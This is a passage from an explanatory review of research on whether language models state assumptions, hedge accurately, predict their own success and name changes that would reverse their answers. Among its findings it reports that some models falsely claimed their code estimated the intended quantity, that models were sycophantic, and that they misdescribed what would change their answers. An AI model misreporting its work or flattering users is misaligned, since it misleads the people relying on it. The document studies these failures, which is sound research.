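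A separate step for finding open choices therefore recovers some of the missing readings, which fits the idea that models often fail to report what they could compute. But Sonnet still missed a reading in 33 of the 111 requests and GPT-6 Sol in 49, so a model can overlook a choice even when finding choices is its only task. (Training may contribute to the silence, because standard benchmarks mark only one reading as correct.)

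Someone seeking advice could copy the procedure by asking the model what their question leaves open before asking for a recommendation. A studio owner might learn that the answer to "can we afford this office?" depends on whether "afford" means covering the rent from current revenue or surviving a bad year. Nobody has tested whether the gain carries over to advice, where there is no query to run and no fixed number of interpretations.

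### Stated assumptions that nobody can check

Even when a model states an assumption, it may not say when the assumption would fail. Liu, Huang and colleagues studied this in *How Far Are We?* (2026), using 97 problems from a Chinese mathematical modelling contest for postgraduates. Contestants turn a practical problem, such as tracking moving targets by radar, into equations, solve them, and write a report. The researchers split each problem into subtasks and scored models' reports out of ten at each of seven stages, including developing assumptions. They then sorted the criticisms of every subtask that scored below eight at the assumptions stage.

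| Criticism of the assumptions | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.2 Instruct | DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testable, but no test given | 70% | 67% | 69% | 74% |
| No conditions given for when they hold | 56% | 58% | 61% | 65% |
| Effect on the result not discussed | 43% | 38% | 45% | 44% |
| Idealised premise left unstated | 41% | 46% | 38% | 44% |
| Unrealistic | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

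The models almost always wrote plausible assumptions, such as that the errors of two radar sensors are independent, but didn't include how to check them or what would make them false. A reader has little reason to object to such a list and no way to use it. A similar assumption in a lease would be "this assumes that the rent stays affordable", with no figure for what counts as affordable.

These percentages cover only subtasks that scored badly, so they don't show how often models make these omissions overall. The exact figures are also in doubt, because the paper's text gives different ones (78–83% for missing tests and 35–42% for missing conditions) from its table. In both versions, missing tests are the most common problem and unrealistic assumptions the least common. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

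A report could score well for its assumptions and still give a poor answer. One report, on how swelling develops around a bleed, scored between 7.1 and 9.5 for its assumptions across four subtasks, but between 0.5 and 3.1 for its code. Liu and colleagues scored assumptions by how well the report set them out, not by whether the answer failed when an assumption was false.

### When the user chooses the method

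Whether a model names an assumption also depends on who chose the method. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, the risk-prediction study in which few responses named a required assumption, found a sharp difference between prompts. In one task, models write code to predict which children reported to a child-welfare hotline will be reported again. The agency wants to know each child's risk if it does not step in, but its records include children whose families it investigated and helped. Code that learns from all the records will therefore make the children who benefit most from help look safe.

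One remedy is to learn only from children whom the agency did not investigate. This works if, among children with the same recorded details, the decision to investigate was unrelated to how they would have fared without help. The agency must also have left some children with each combination of recorded details uninvestigated.

When the prompt told the newer models to use this remedy, 54 of 150 responses named at least one such assumption. When the prompt only described the setting and the models chose a procedure themselves, 133 of 139 did. For older models, the counts were 7 of 174 and 51 of 85, respectively. The prompts also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause. But it suggests that models state the assumptions behind methods they choose and often leave out those behind methods the user chooses. The omission matters most when the user doesn't know the method's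 assumptions.

The study also counted a separate problem, misleading claims, in which a response claimed to estimate the intended quantity but its code estimated something else or its explanation described the code inaccurately. Under three prompts that described the setting, 8.1% of responses (131 of 1,619) from six models tested in August 2026 made such claims, compared with 0.15% (2 of 1,350) from five newer models tested in September.

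Most of that fall comes from better code rather than more honest descriptions. The older models' code missed the target in 579 responses, and 129 of those (22%) contained a false claim of success. The newer models' code missed the target only five times, so there were few chances for a false claim.

Prompts without any guidance are more informative, because the newer models' code still missed the target in 296 of 450 responses. At most five of those 296 (under 2%) contained a misleading claim, compared with at most 20 of 493 (4%) for the older models. At least 109 of the 296 contained an explicit warning that the code did not estimate outcomes without intervention. One response, about a job-training programme, included this note on its predictions: "It does not estimate earnings without training."

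Such a warning accurately describes the code and identifies the actual error. By this count, warnings covered at least 37% of the errors. But the newer models could have fixed the flaws they often warned about, since their code was right in 1,345 of 1,350 responses once the prompt described the setting. In SpecBridge, by contrast, models often failed to mention a reading that they could compute.

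The rates in these three studies can't be compared directly. SpecBridge asked models for their assumptions and checked whether they named one particular choice known to change the answer. The risk-prediction study didn't ask for assumptions, and gave credit for naming any one that a procedure required. Liu and colleagues counted faults among weak answers. SpecBridge comes closest to testing whether a stated condition predicts error, because a single answer is wrong by construction if the user meant the other reading. But it can't measure how often users mean that other reading.

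### Assumptions about the person asking

A model can also make assumptions about the user. If the studio owner writes "We've found our dream office. Are we mad to sign?", the reply will depend on whether the owner seems to want reassurance or an assessment. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm users excessively), Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to state such assumptions. The models scored nine assumptions from 0 to 1, such as that the user is seeking validation, is in the right, or wants information.

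On questions about personal conflicts, the models assumed that users strongly wanted validation, with average scores above 0.72. For questions phrased to seek reassurance, 94% of answers from one group of participants said that the asker mainly wanted emotional support or validation. The figure was only 58% in a second group, who imagined putting the same questions to an AI system. The two groups' survey questions were worded differently, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the models' assumption is often doubtful, and the user is best placed to correct it.

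The stated assumptions also matched the replies. The higher a model scored the user's need for emotional support, the more validating its reply was, with an average correlation of 0.62. But the model wrote the scores just before the reply, and asking for scores sometimes made replies more sycophantic. The match may only show that a model stays consistent with what it has just written.

To look for a causal link, Cheng and colleagues turned to the models' internal workings. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers trained *probes*, simple formulas that estimate an assumption's score from those numbers:

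estimated score = v · h + b

Here v is a list of learned weights, which amounts to a direction within the model's representations, and b is a constant. They then changed the numbers while the model wrote its reply, by adding a multiple α of that direction:

h (steered) = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it. Steering towards "wants emotional support" and similar assumptions made replies more validating with nearly all the probes, and steering towards "wants information" or "wants practical help" made them less validating. Steering with probes trained on sycophancy also worked, but in the worst case it cut an automated score of reply quality by more than half, compared with a largest drop of about 10% for the assumption probes within the range tested. The assumption probes therefore seem to detect something more specific than sycophancy.

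This is good evidence that something related to the stated assumptions influences the replies. It is weaker evidence that a model's statement names what its own reply depends on, because only 18 of the 63 probes were trained on scores from the model being probed, and the rest were trained on another model's scores. For Llama-8B, the smaller of the two steered models, scores from Llama-70B produced better probes than its own scores did. The probes may simply detect emotional language in the prompt, which any competent reader would notice. Steering would then show that a model replies warmly when it represents a message as emotional, regardless of what it says about its assumptions.

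Other results support the same conclusion. If the probes had found the assumptions that the models state, steering should also have changed the statements. Steering changed them in the expected direction for 17 of 27 probes in the larger model and 15 of 36 in the smaller one. The researchers had expected steering towards "wants objectivity" to reduce sycophancy, but it made replies vaguer. Effects on factual errors were small. A conference abstract of *Verbalizing LLMs' Assumptions to Reduce Sycophancy* presents the intervention as causal without qualification, but in the full paper the researchers concede that the probes may capture correlated features of language and that an unidentified cause may produce both the assumptions and the replies.

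A simpler experiment would test the statements directly. A researcher could add "I want an honest assessment, not reassurance" to each question and see whether replies change most where the model had said that the user wanted reassurance. Cheng and colleagues similarly added sentences telling the model to assume, or not to assume, that the user was seeking emotional support, but they measured changes in the probes' estimates rather than in the replies.

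## Do caveats and confidence statements appear where the errors are?

A model that doesn't state its assumptions can still signal doubt with a hedge such as "I think" or a low probability. Neither shows what could go wrong, but both would be useful if they appeared mainly with wrong answers. They are also easier to test than stated conditions, because nobody has to judge whether a condition held.

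### Hedges that nobody asked for

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models (models anyone can download) 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", and the correct answer stayed the same. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring, and two of them then rated whether each answer was right and whether it contained a hedge.

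When a detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and the error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, a difference far too large to be chance. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

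| | Answer wrong | Answer right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 200 |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 969 |
| Total | 518 | 651 | 1,169 |

Measured the same way as stated conditions, hedges have a lift of 1.44, cover 24.7% of the errors and have a false-alarm rate of 11.1%. Knowing whether an answer is hedged removes only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether it is wrong. A reader who discarded every hedged answer would avoid 128 errors and lose 72 correct answers, and the error rate would fall only from 44.3% to 40.2%.

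The AUROC was 0.56, barely above guessing. According to the table, if a wrong answer is paired at random with a right one, only the wrong answer has a hedge in about 22% of pairs, and only the right answer has one in about 8%. The other 70% are ties, which count as half, so hedges alone give an AUROC of about 0.22 + 0.70 ÷ 2 = 0.57. The reported figure differs slightly because the researchers also separated plain wording from emphatic wording. With over a thousand answers, a study can detect a relationship between hedges and errors even though most errors have no hedge.

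Hedges didn't reliably show which answers were guesses either. Wrong answers to incomplete questions had a hedge 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for complete questions, and that difference could be chance. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) named the person or thing the model had assumed, or pointed out that something was missing. Conditions that the user could check at once, such as "Assuming you mean Geronimo", were much rarer than vague hedges. Models pointed out what the question left open far more often in the database study, but there they were instructed to state their assumptions.

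The study's settings probably discouraged caveats. The researchers used the lowest reasoning setting on three models, turned reasoning off on the other two, and told all five to answer "accurately and concisely". They tested no proprietary models. Fourteen of the questions referred to answer options that the models couldn't see, which inflated the error rates. The two raters agreed only moderately on hedging until they reread the definitions and scored the wording again. They counted words such as "likely" as unhedged, so some of the 75.3% contained a weak signal of doubt.

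Models that hedge too rarely could hedge at a lower level of doubt. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) considers this for a task in which models place pieces with a human partner. Hedging whenever a model's measured uncertainty was above the median would flag 57–68% of wrong placements, but also 41–48% of correct ones. A lower threshold gives more warnings, but they can't be much more accurate than the uncertainty measure they are based on, which had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.66 here.

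### Asking for hedges

Models hedge more when asked to. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and checked whether the wording of each answer matched the model's own consistency. They sampled 20 further responses to the same question and measured how many supported each assertion. Another model rated how decisive the assertion sounded, from 0 to 1. The score for an answer is

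1 − average of |decisiveness − consistency|

If a model states a claim as plain fact (decisiveness 1) but only a fifth of the samples support it, the claim scores 1 − |1 − 0.2| = 0.2. The overall score weights every level of consistency equally, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5.

The models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 when they weren't asked to hedge, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of four simple requests for each set of questions. A longer prompt, which described the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging language, helped more. On one set of trivia questions, it raised GPT-4o-Mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. Hedging examples without that description raised the score to about 0.69, so most of the gain came from the examples.

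*MetaFaith* calls this match "faithful", but it differs from faithfulness in a stated condition and doesn't measure correctness. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times is perfectly consistent, so adding a hedge would lower its score. *MetaFaith* also tests two methods for bringing confidence closer to accuracy. For GPT-4o-Mini on the same trivia questions, one cut the score from 0.57 to 0.13 and the other cut it to 0.21. A prompt that improves the score may therefore do little to put hedges on wrong answers.

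A model could also use hedges in its own way. If a model always used "perhaps" for answers it repeats 60% of the time, a regular user could learn what the word meant, even if people use it differently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for such model-specific meanings in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, then calculated how consistent each model's answers were, on average, when it used each phrase.

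The averages didn't carry over well from one kind of task to another. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's averages were off by 0.11 on new questions of the same kind and by 0.26 on a different kind of question. Within a task, the averages for different phrases were also close together, so a reader may learn much the same thing from "probably" as from "possibly".

Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across tasks, but largely because unhedged answers ranked consistently. When Liu and Cohan left out those answers, the correlation between rankings for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest models, showed no drop. For most of the other models compared, the reader learns more from whether an answer is hedged than from which hedge it uses.

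### Predicting success on a whole task

A probability can express finer differences than a hedge, and a model can give one before it starts a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks they would solve above those they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models showed signs of improvement.

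In a second experiment, models received nine offers in a row to attempt a programming task, earning a dollar if they completed it and losing a dollar if they failed. The researchers chose tasks that a model had an even chance of being able to do, so accepting every offer earned nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective as its failures accumulated, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting offers and roughly broke even. The models' choices made sense given the probabilities they stated, so their losses came mainly from overestimating their chances of success.

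In a test on 499 software repairs, Barkan and colleagues also asked models for a new estimate after every use of a tool. They expected the estimates to improve as the models learned how the work was going, but all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models set to reason at length did no better than the others. A warning collected late in a task is therefore not necessarily better than one collected at the start.

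More recent results also show stated probabilities that are too high but still useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. The model stated a probability for each problem in August 2026 and then worked on the problems until September 1. It solved nine of the 87 that were well posed and still open.

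| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The model gave itself an average 61.7% chance of success, but its success rate was 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, and a mathematician with time for only a few of these problems would have done well to start with those rated highest. The evidence for this ranking comes from very few successes, and some were related, since one argument solved two linked problems and another solved three. The model also left out problems it rated below 50%, so we can't tell from this study how it ranks problems it expects to fail on.

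In the high-confidence failures, the stated probability didn't identify which step might be wrong. The model gave one problem a 90% chance, then reduced it to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction as nearly a proof. From a caveat such as "This fails if the inequalities can't be proved in every case", a mathematician would have known which step to examine first.

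Smaller models can be much worse at predicting their own success. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to estimate their chances of success on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on another. Two models small enough to run on a consumer device overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

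### Explaining why a model is unsure

A few researchers have tried to attach a reason to the doubt. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a method called CLUE for models that judge whether two pieces of evidence support a claim, refute it or do neither. It calculates the model's uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities the model gives to these three verdicts, and then looks for the agreements and conflicts behind it:

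1. It examines the model's attention, a set of internal weights that link each word of the input to the others, in the part of the final layer that matters most to the verdict.
2. It groups strongly linked words into pairs of phrases, such as a phrase from the claim and one from the evidence.
3. Another model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. The three most heavily weighted pairs go into a prompt, and the model gives its verdict and explains how these pairs affect its certainty.

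A second version also steers the model's attention towards the chosen phrases while it writes.

To score faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input, measured how much the model's uncertainty changed, and checked whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word. Faithful explanations should mention the word more often when it changes the uncertainty. The score is the correlation between the size of the change and whether the explanation mentions the word.

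Three models that were only asked to explain their uncertainty were slightly more likely to mention words that made little difference, with correlations from −0.03 to −0.13 across both sets of claims. CLUE raised every correlation above zero, but the highest was 0.102, so the size of the change accounts for about 1% of the variation in whether an explanation mentions a word. The test is also indirect, because whether an explanation repeats a stray adjective is weak evidence of whether the conflict it names causes the doubt. A more direct test would remove one side of the conflict and check whether the model's uncertainty falls.

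Human ratings provide limited support. Twelve people ranked three explanations of each verdict, two of which came from versions of CLUE. CLUE explanations came first 68% of the time for overall quality and 73% for helpfulness. These shares appear to combine the two versions, in which case random ranking would give 67%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes how understandable an explanation seems from whether it helps someone reach a goal, such as a more accurate decision. The ratings measured people's impressions, and nobody tested whether readers caught more of the model's mistakes.

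Even an accurate report that sources conflict may not show whether the answer is wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) studied models that answer from supplied facts as well as from memory, and measured how much the supplied facts changed the model's predictions for the next word. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the change was somewhat larger when the supplied facts were wrong. But among questions with wrong facts, it averaged 0.375 when the model's answer from memory was right and 0.367 when that answer was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. A reader therefore can't use the size of a conflict to decide whether to trust the model's memory. "My sources disagree about the landlord's rights" is still useful to the owner of the design studio, who can settle the matter by reading the contract.

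### Does a named condition add anything to a number?

These studies test confidence numbers, hedges or reasons for doubt, but leave open whether a stated condition for being wrong predicts errors better than a confidence number does. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. Its method breaks the claim that an AI agent completed its task into smaller claims that must all be true. For a software repair, the smaller claims might be that the reported bug is gone and that the repair introduced no new ones. The negation of each smaller claim is a possible failure condition. A model collects evidence for and against each one from the record of the agent's work and estimates the chance that it is true. The method then multiplies these estimates together.

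On three sets of tasks, multiplying a model's confidence estimates for smaller claims gave a lower (better) Brier score than the confidence the same model stated directly. Telling the model to reason in terms of smaller claims, without estimating each one, didn't produce the same benefit. However, multiplication lowers the final number whatever the claims are about. Five claims at 90% each give 59%, and since models tend to be overconfident, a lower number will often be more accurate. To show that the particular claims matter, King and colleagues would also have to compare their method with a directly stated number lowered by a similar amount.

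A regression deals with this problem by correcting the confidence number first. Let c be the model's stated chance that its answer is right, and let X be 1 if the stated condition held and 0 if it did not. The researcher fits two models to the same answers:

- number alone: log-odds of error = a + b × log-odds of c
- number and condition: log-odds of error = a + b × log-odds of c + d × X

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p ÷ (1 − p)). The constants a and b correct for overconfidence, and the researcher estimates them separately for each model. If d is zero, the condition adds no information to the stated confidence. If d is 0.7, the odds of an error are about twice as high when the condition held, among answers with the same stated confidence. The researcher then compares the two models' predictions on questions not used in the fitting, because an extra term nearly always improves the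 fit to the original data.

Suppose the 1,000 business decisions from the earlier example, with the same totals, fall into two groups by stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Wrong when condition held | Wrong when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 65 of 100 | 135 of 300 |
| High | 25 of 100 | 75 of 500 |

Here the condition adds information beyond the stated confidence. The error rate is 65% with a condition and 45% without one when confidence is low, and 25% and 15% when confidence is high, so the odds of error roughly double at both levels. But a condition could merely mark low confidence, just as it can merely mark hard questions. An owner who already had the confidence number would then learn nothing from the condition.

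Even in the favourable case, the condition adds little to the corrected confidence number. The corrected number alone lowers the Brier score from 0.2100 to 0.1833, and adding the condition lowers it to 0.1795. A study would need about 1,900 independent cases for an 80% chance of detecting that second reduction, compared with about 1,400 when the condition was used without a confidence number.

The number-alone model should also include any simple signals that take the user no extra work to get. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small Qwen model carried out simulated household tasks. Among attempts at the same task, its stated confidence ranked successes above failures with an AUROC of 0.651, while the number of steps taken so far gave 0.750. A condition that improves on stated confidence might therefore add nothing once the step count is included.

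If a model first lists the conditions under which its answer would be wrong, that could change the confidence it states afterwards. The researcher should therefore ask for the confidence first, or ask for the confidence and the list in separate conversations.

Part of a condition's value comes from checking it. An owner who finds a redevelopment clause in the lease has information that the model lacked when it stated its confidence. A fair comparison would give the model that information and ask for its confidence again. If the new confidence predicts errors as well as the old confidence and the condition together, it fully accounts for the clause. The condition may still have helped by telling the owner what to look up. To measure that, the researcher could have other owners spend the same half hour checking an item from a standard leasing checklist, give the model what they find, and compare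 how much its confidence improves as a predictor of errors in each group.

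## Can a model say which change would reverse its answer?

Testing whether a condition predicts errors takes hundreds of outcomes, but anyone can test within minutes whether a model's answer depends on that condition. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that assesses the risk of heart disease. It predicts a high risk for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 mmHg. His doctor asks what would have to be different for it to predict a low risk, and the model replies that a blood pressure of 110 would have been enough. This reply is a *self-generated counterfactual*, the model's description of a change to the input that would supposedly have changed its answer.

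To check the claim, the doctor opens a new conversation, enters the same patient with a blood pressure of 110, and sees whether the model now predicts a low risk. If it does, but would also have done so at 130, the claim was true but exaggerated how much the blood pressure had to change. If the model had named 134 instead and still predicted a high risk at 134, the claim would have been false.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) introduced this test for language models in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* In one of their prompts, they asked a model to reverse the sentiment of a paragraph, such as a film review, with as few edits as possible.

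Testing the change in a new conversation matters because a model's earlier claim can influence its later answer. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven open-weight models to rewrite school maths problems so that their answers would become a particular number. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16 pounds to one problem. Asked to make the answer 25, it changed one starting weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem was 22, but the model answered 26. Across the seven models, the models gave the intended answer to 0–13% of their rewritten problems in a new conversation, compared with 17–86% when they could still see the earlier exchange. Maths is an unusually hard case because the rewritten problem has to produce one exact number, not just a different answer.

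### Finding the true threshold

Testing a change in a new conversation shows whether it reverses the model's answer, but not whether a smaller change would also have reversed it. Mayne and colleagues could check both in three small tasks, including the income task described earlier, because they had each model's answer to every possible case.

| The model predicts whether | From | Possible cases |
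|---|---|---|
| a person earns over $50,000 | age, education | 1,920 |
| a house costs over $1.5 million | floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 1,600 |
| a patient has heart disease | age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 1,936 |

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model.

*Validity* is the share of cases in which the model's alteration flips its prediction. To measure how large an alteration is, the researchers divided the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaged the results over all the features. *Excess distance* compares the model's alteration with the best possible one:

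excess distance = distance to the model's altered case − distance to the nearest case that flips the prediction

Blood pressure in the heart disease task runs from 110 to 180 in steps of 10. Suppose a patient's is 140, the model gives 110 as the value that would flip its prediction, and the nearest case that actually flips it is 130 with nothing else changed. With four features, the model's change has a distance of (30 ÷ 70) ÷ 4 = 0.107, and the smallest sufficient change has a distance of (10 ÷ 70) ÷ 4 = 0.036, so the excess distance is 0.071. A perfect answer scores 0, and a score near 1 means overshooting by almost the full range of the data.

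### Too far or not far enough

The researchers made the request in two ways. One prompt simply asked for a change that would flip the prediction. The other asked for the smallest such change, explained how to calculate distance, and told the model to land just across its own "internal decision boundary". These are averages over the seven models, with excess distance covering only the alterations that worked:

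| Task | Validity, any change | Excess distance, any change | Validity, smallest change | Excess distance, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the models could name any change, they nearly always named one that worked but was far larger than necessary. Every change o3 named reversed its answer on all three tasks (100% validity), but the excess distances were 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When o3 had to make a house cost more than $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the data, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors.

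When the models had to name the smallest change, they mostly named one that was too small to work. Average validity on the income task fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. A tiny change can flip a prediction only if the original case was already close to the threshold, so a model that always makes tiny changes will get low excess distances, like those in the last column, even if it can't locate the threshold.

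Models rarely found the smallest change that would reverse their answer. On average, they did so in 2.9% of cases when they could name any change that would reverse it and in 14.9% when they had to name the smallest. No model exceeded 32% on any task. More capable models weren't clearly better, and neither were models that reason at length before answering.

### Why the models fail

If a model's predictions changed from one conversation to the next, it would have no fixed threshold to report. To test whether they did, Mayne and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 wordings, with settings that made its answers more random. Its predictions stayed the same except in a narrow band around the threshold. Of the alterations that had originally failed to reverse the prediction, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings.

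Bad arithmetic is another possible explanation, since a model can't find the nearest case if it can't compare distances. The researchers gave each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions on which of four houses was closest to a given one. o3 answered all of them correctly, and the two DeepSeek reasoning models got more than 98% right. The other four models got 58–72% right, so arithmetic may explain some of their failures. But it can't explain why o3's smallest changes failed in 50–68% of cases, depending on the task.

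The pattern also held when the method changed. Rewording each request in twenty ways made little difference to Llama's results. Under three other measures of distance, Llama's validity was 100% when it could name any change and 12–13% when it had to name the smallest.

The remaining explanation is that models are bad at predicting their own answers. The researchers read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning about house prices and found no explicit attempt to predict its own answer. The model instead reasoned about the housing market, for example that "more bathrooms usually mean a higher price". This kind of knowledge shows which way to change the input, but not where this model switches answers.

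They then gave the same model a six-step procedure. It had to propose an altered house, predict what it would answer if it saw that house in a new conversation, adjust the proposal, and repeat this for at least five houses. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, while the average excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033. The model's predictions during the procedure were often wrong.

Mayne and colleagues suggest that training is responsible, because it rewards models for knowing about the world and never for predicting what they would answer in another conversation. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it mainly by ruling out alternatives. They examined the reasoning of only one model on one task, and written reasoning may leave out part of what determines the answer.

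### What a user can do about it

These models could name an extreme case that would change their answer, but usually not the threshold, which is mostly what users need. A user can still find the threshold by starting from the extreme case and asking again with other values. For example, if the model advises the owner of the design studio in Manchester to sign at an annual rent of £30,000 but not at £90,000, the owner can open a new conversation and try £60,000. If the model still recommends signing, the threshold lies between £60,000 and £90,000, and the next figure to try is £75,000. Six such questions shrink the £60,000 gap between the two original rents to less than £1,000. This works if the recommendation switches only once as the rent rises, and the owner should repeat each question a few times in case the answers vary.

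The owner could also set the threshold by telling the model to recommend signing only if the chance of success is above, say, 70%. Models don't reliably follow such instructions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave open-weight models a threshold for answering and the probability that their answer was right. When the stated threshold rose by 0.40, the threshold the models in effect applied rose by only 0.07 to 0.31 in two model families and fell in a third. But in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), more capable models came significantly closer to the thresholds in their instructions. Weaker models often applied a different threshold when the same decision appeared as a bet.

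### Free text and newer models

The three tasks are artificial, with at most four features each. Mayne and colleagues expect models to do worse on realistic problems, which have more features. Yet larger models do much better at flipping their own answers about ordinary text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten older open-weight models classify film reviews as positive or negative and judge whether one statement follows from another, then edit the text as little as possible to flip their own answers. The largest model in each of two families succeeded in 82–96% of cases, depending on the task and prompt, while the smallest succeeded in 3–55%.

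One of those models was Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the Llama model whose smallest changes worked only 10–25% of the time in the tests with tables of features. The difference probably comes from the kind of edit. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" reverses a judgement completely, whereas a blood pressure reading can change by a single step. In an example from the study's prompts, the edit replaces all three criticisms of a film with praise. One replacement might have been enough, but Kalyvas and colleagues measured only how much of the original text survived, not how far the edit went past the point where the answer changes. A model can therefore achieve high validity on film reviews without knowing where that point is.

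The results also show that a convincing explanation can be less accurate. In one version of the test, models first listed the words behind their answer and then edited only those. The edits usually overlapped more with the words human annotators had marked as important, but they didn't consistently flip more answers.

Medical cases are closer to real advice. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models, most of them small, 150 questions from a US medical exam dataset and asked for the smallest realistic change to each case that would make a specified different answer correct. In one success, a model raised a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which raised the correct dose of a blood thinner from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In one failure, a model changed a patient with bowel disease from a man to a woman, but its answer stayed the same.

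Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25%) met all the criteria. In 385, the model's answer didn't change, and in 175 the model changed too much of the case. Another 104 merely restated the new answer. One model answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly but produced an acceptable change for only 10%. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models, made most of the judgements about whether changes were realistic, including judgements of its own changes. Some of the required answers may also have been impossible to reach with a small change.

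Newer models also make mistakes about what would change their answers. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models for the combined weight of Grace, who weighs 125 pounds, and Alex, who weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. The correct total is 623 pounds. The researchers then added a note that Alex's recorded weight was 497 pounds, one less than the calculation gives. GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. When asked separately whether the note would change their answer, both said they would ignore it and rely on the calculation.

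Models can also name a conspicuous part of a prompt as important when it has no effect. In another problem, about how many hours a jigsaw puzzle would take, Claude Opus 4.7 did not follow an instruction to give a smaller number than the true one, but named that instruction as the part whose removal would most change its answer. When the instruction was removed, the answer stayed the same in all five attempts. Removing the request for an answer in hours changed the answer in all five attempts, usually from 1 to 60.

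Zeng and colleagues tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. They compared each score with that of a simple guessing rule, because always replying "no change" is right 95% of the time if only 5% of edits change a model's answer. The best model averaged 0.147 on a scale where 0 is no better than the rule and 1 is the maximum. Training raised the scores of three open-weight models. For one kind of question, models had to write an edit that would flip their answer, but any edit that did so got full credit, however large. It is therefore still unknown whether the newest models can name their own thresholds.

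When a model describes itself, it may be describing AI models in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24 on average. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28, and frontier models showed no clear advantage in predicting themselves. The study tested predictions of overall rates rather than single answers, but its results fit the mistakes above, in which models described what a sensible solver would do.

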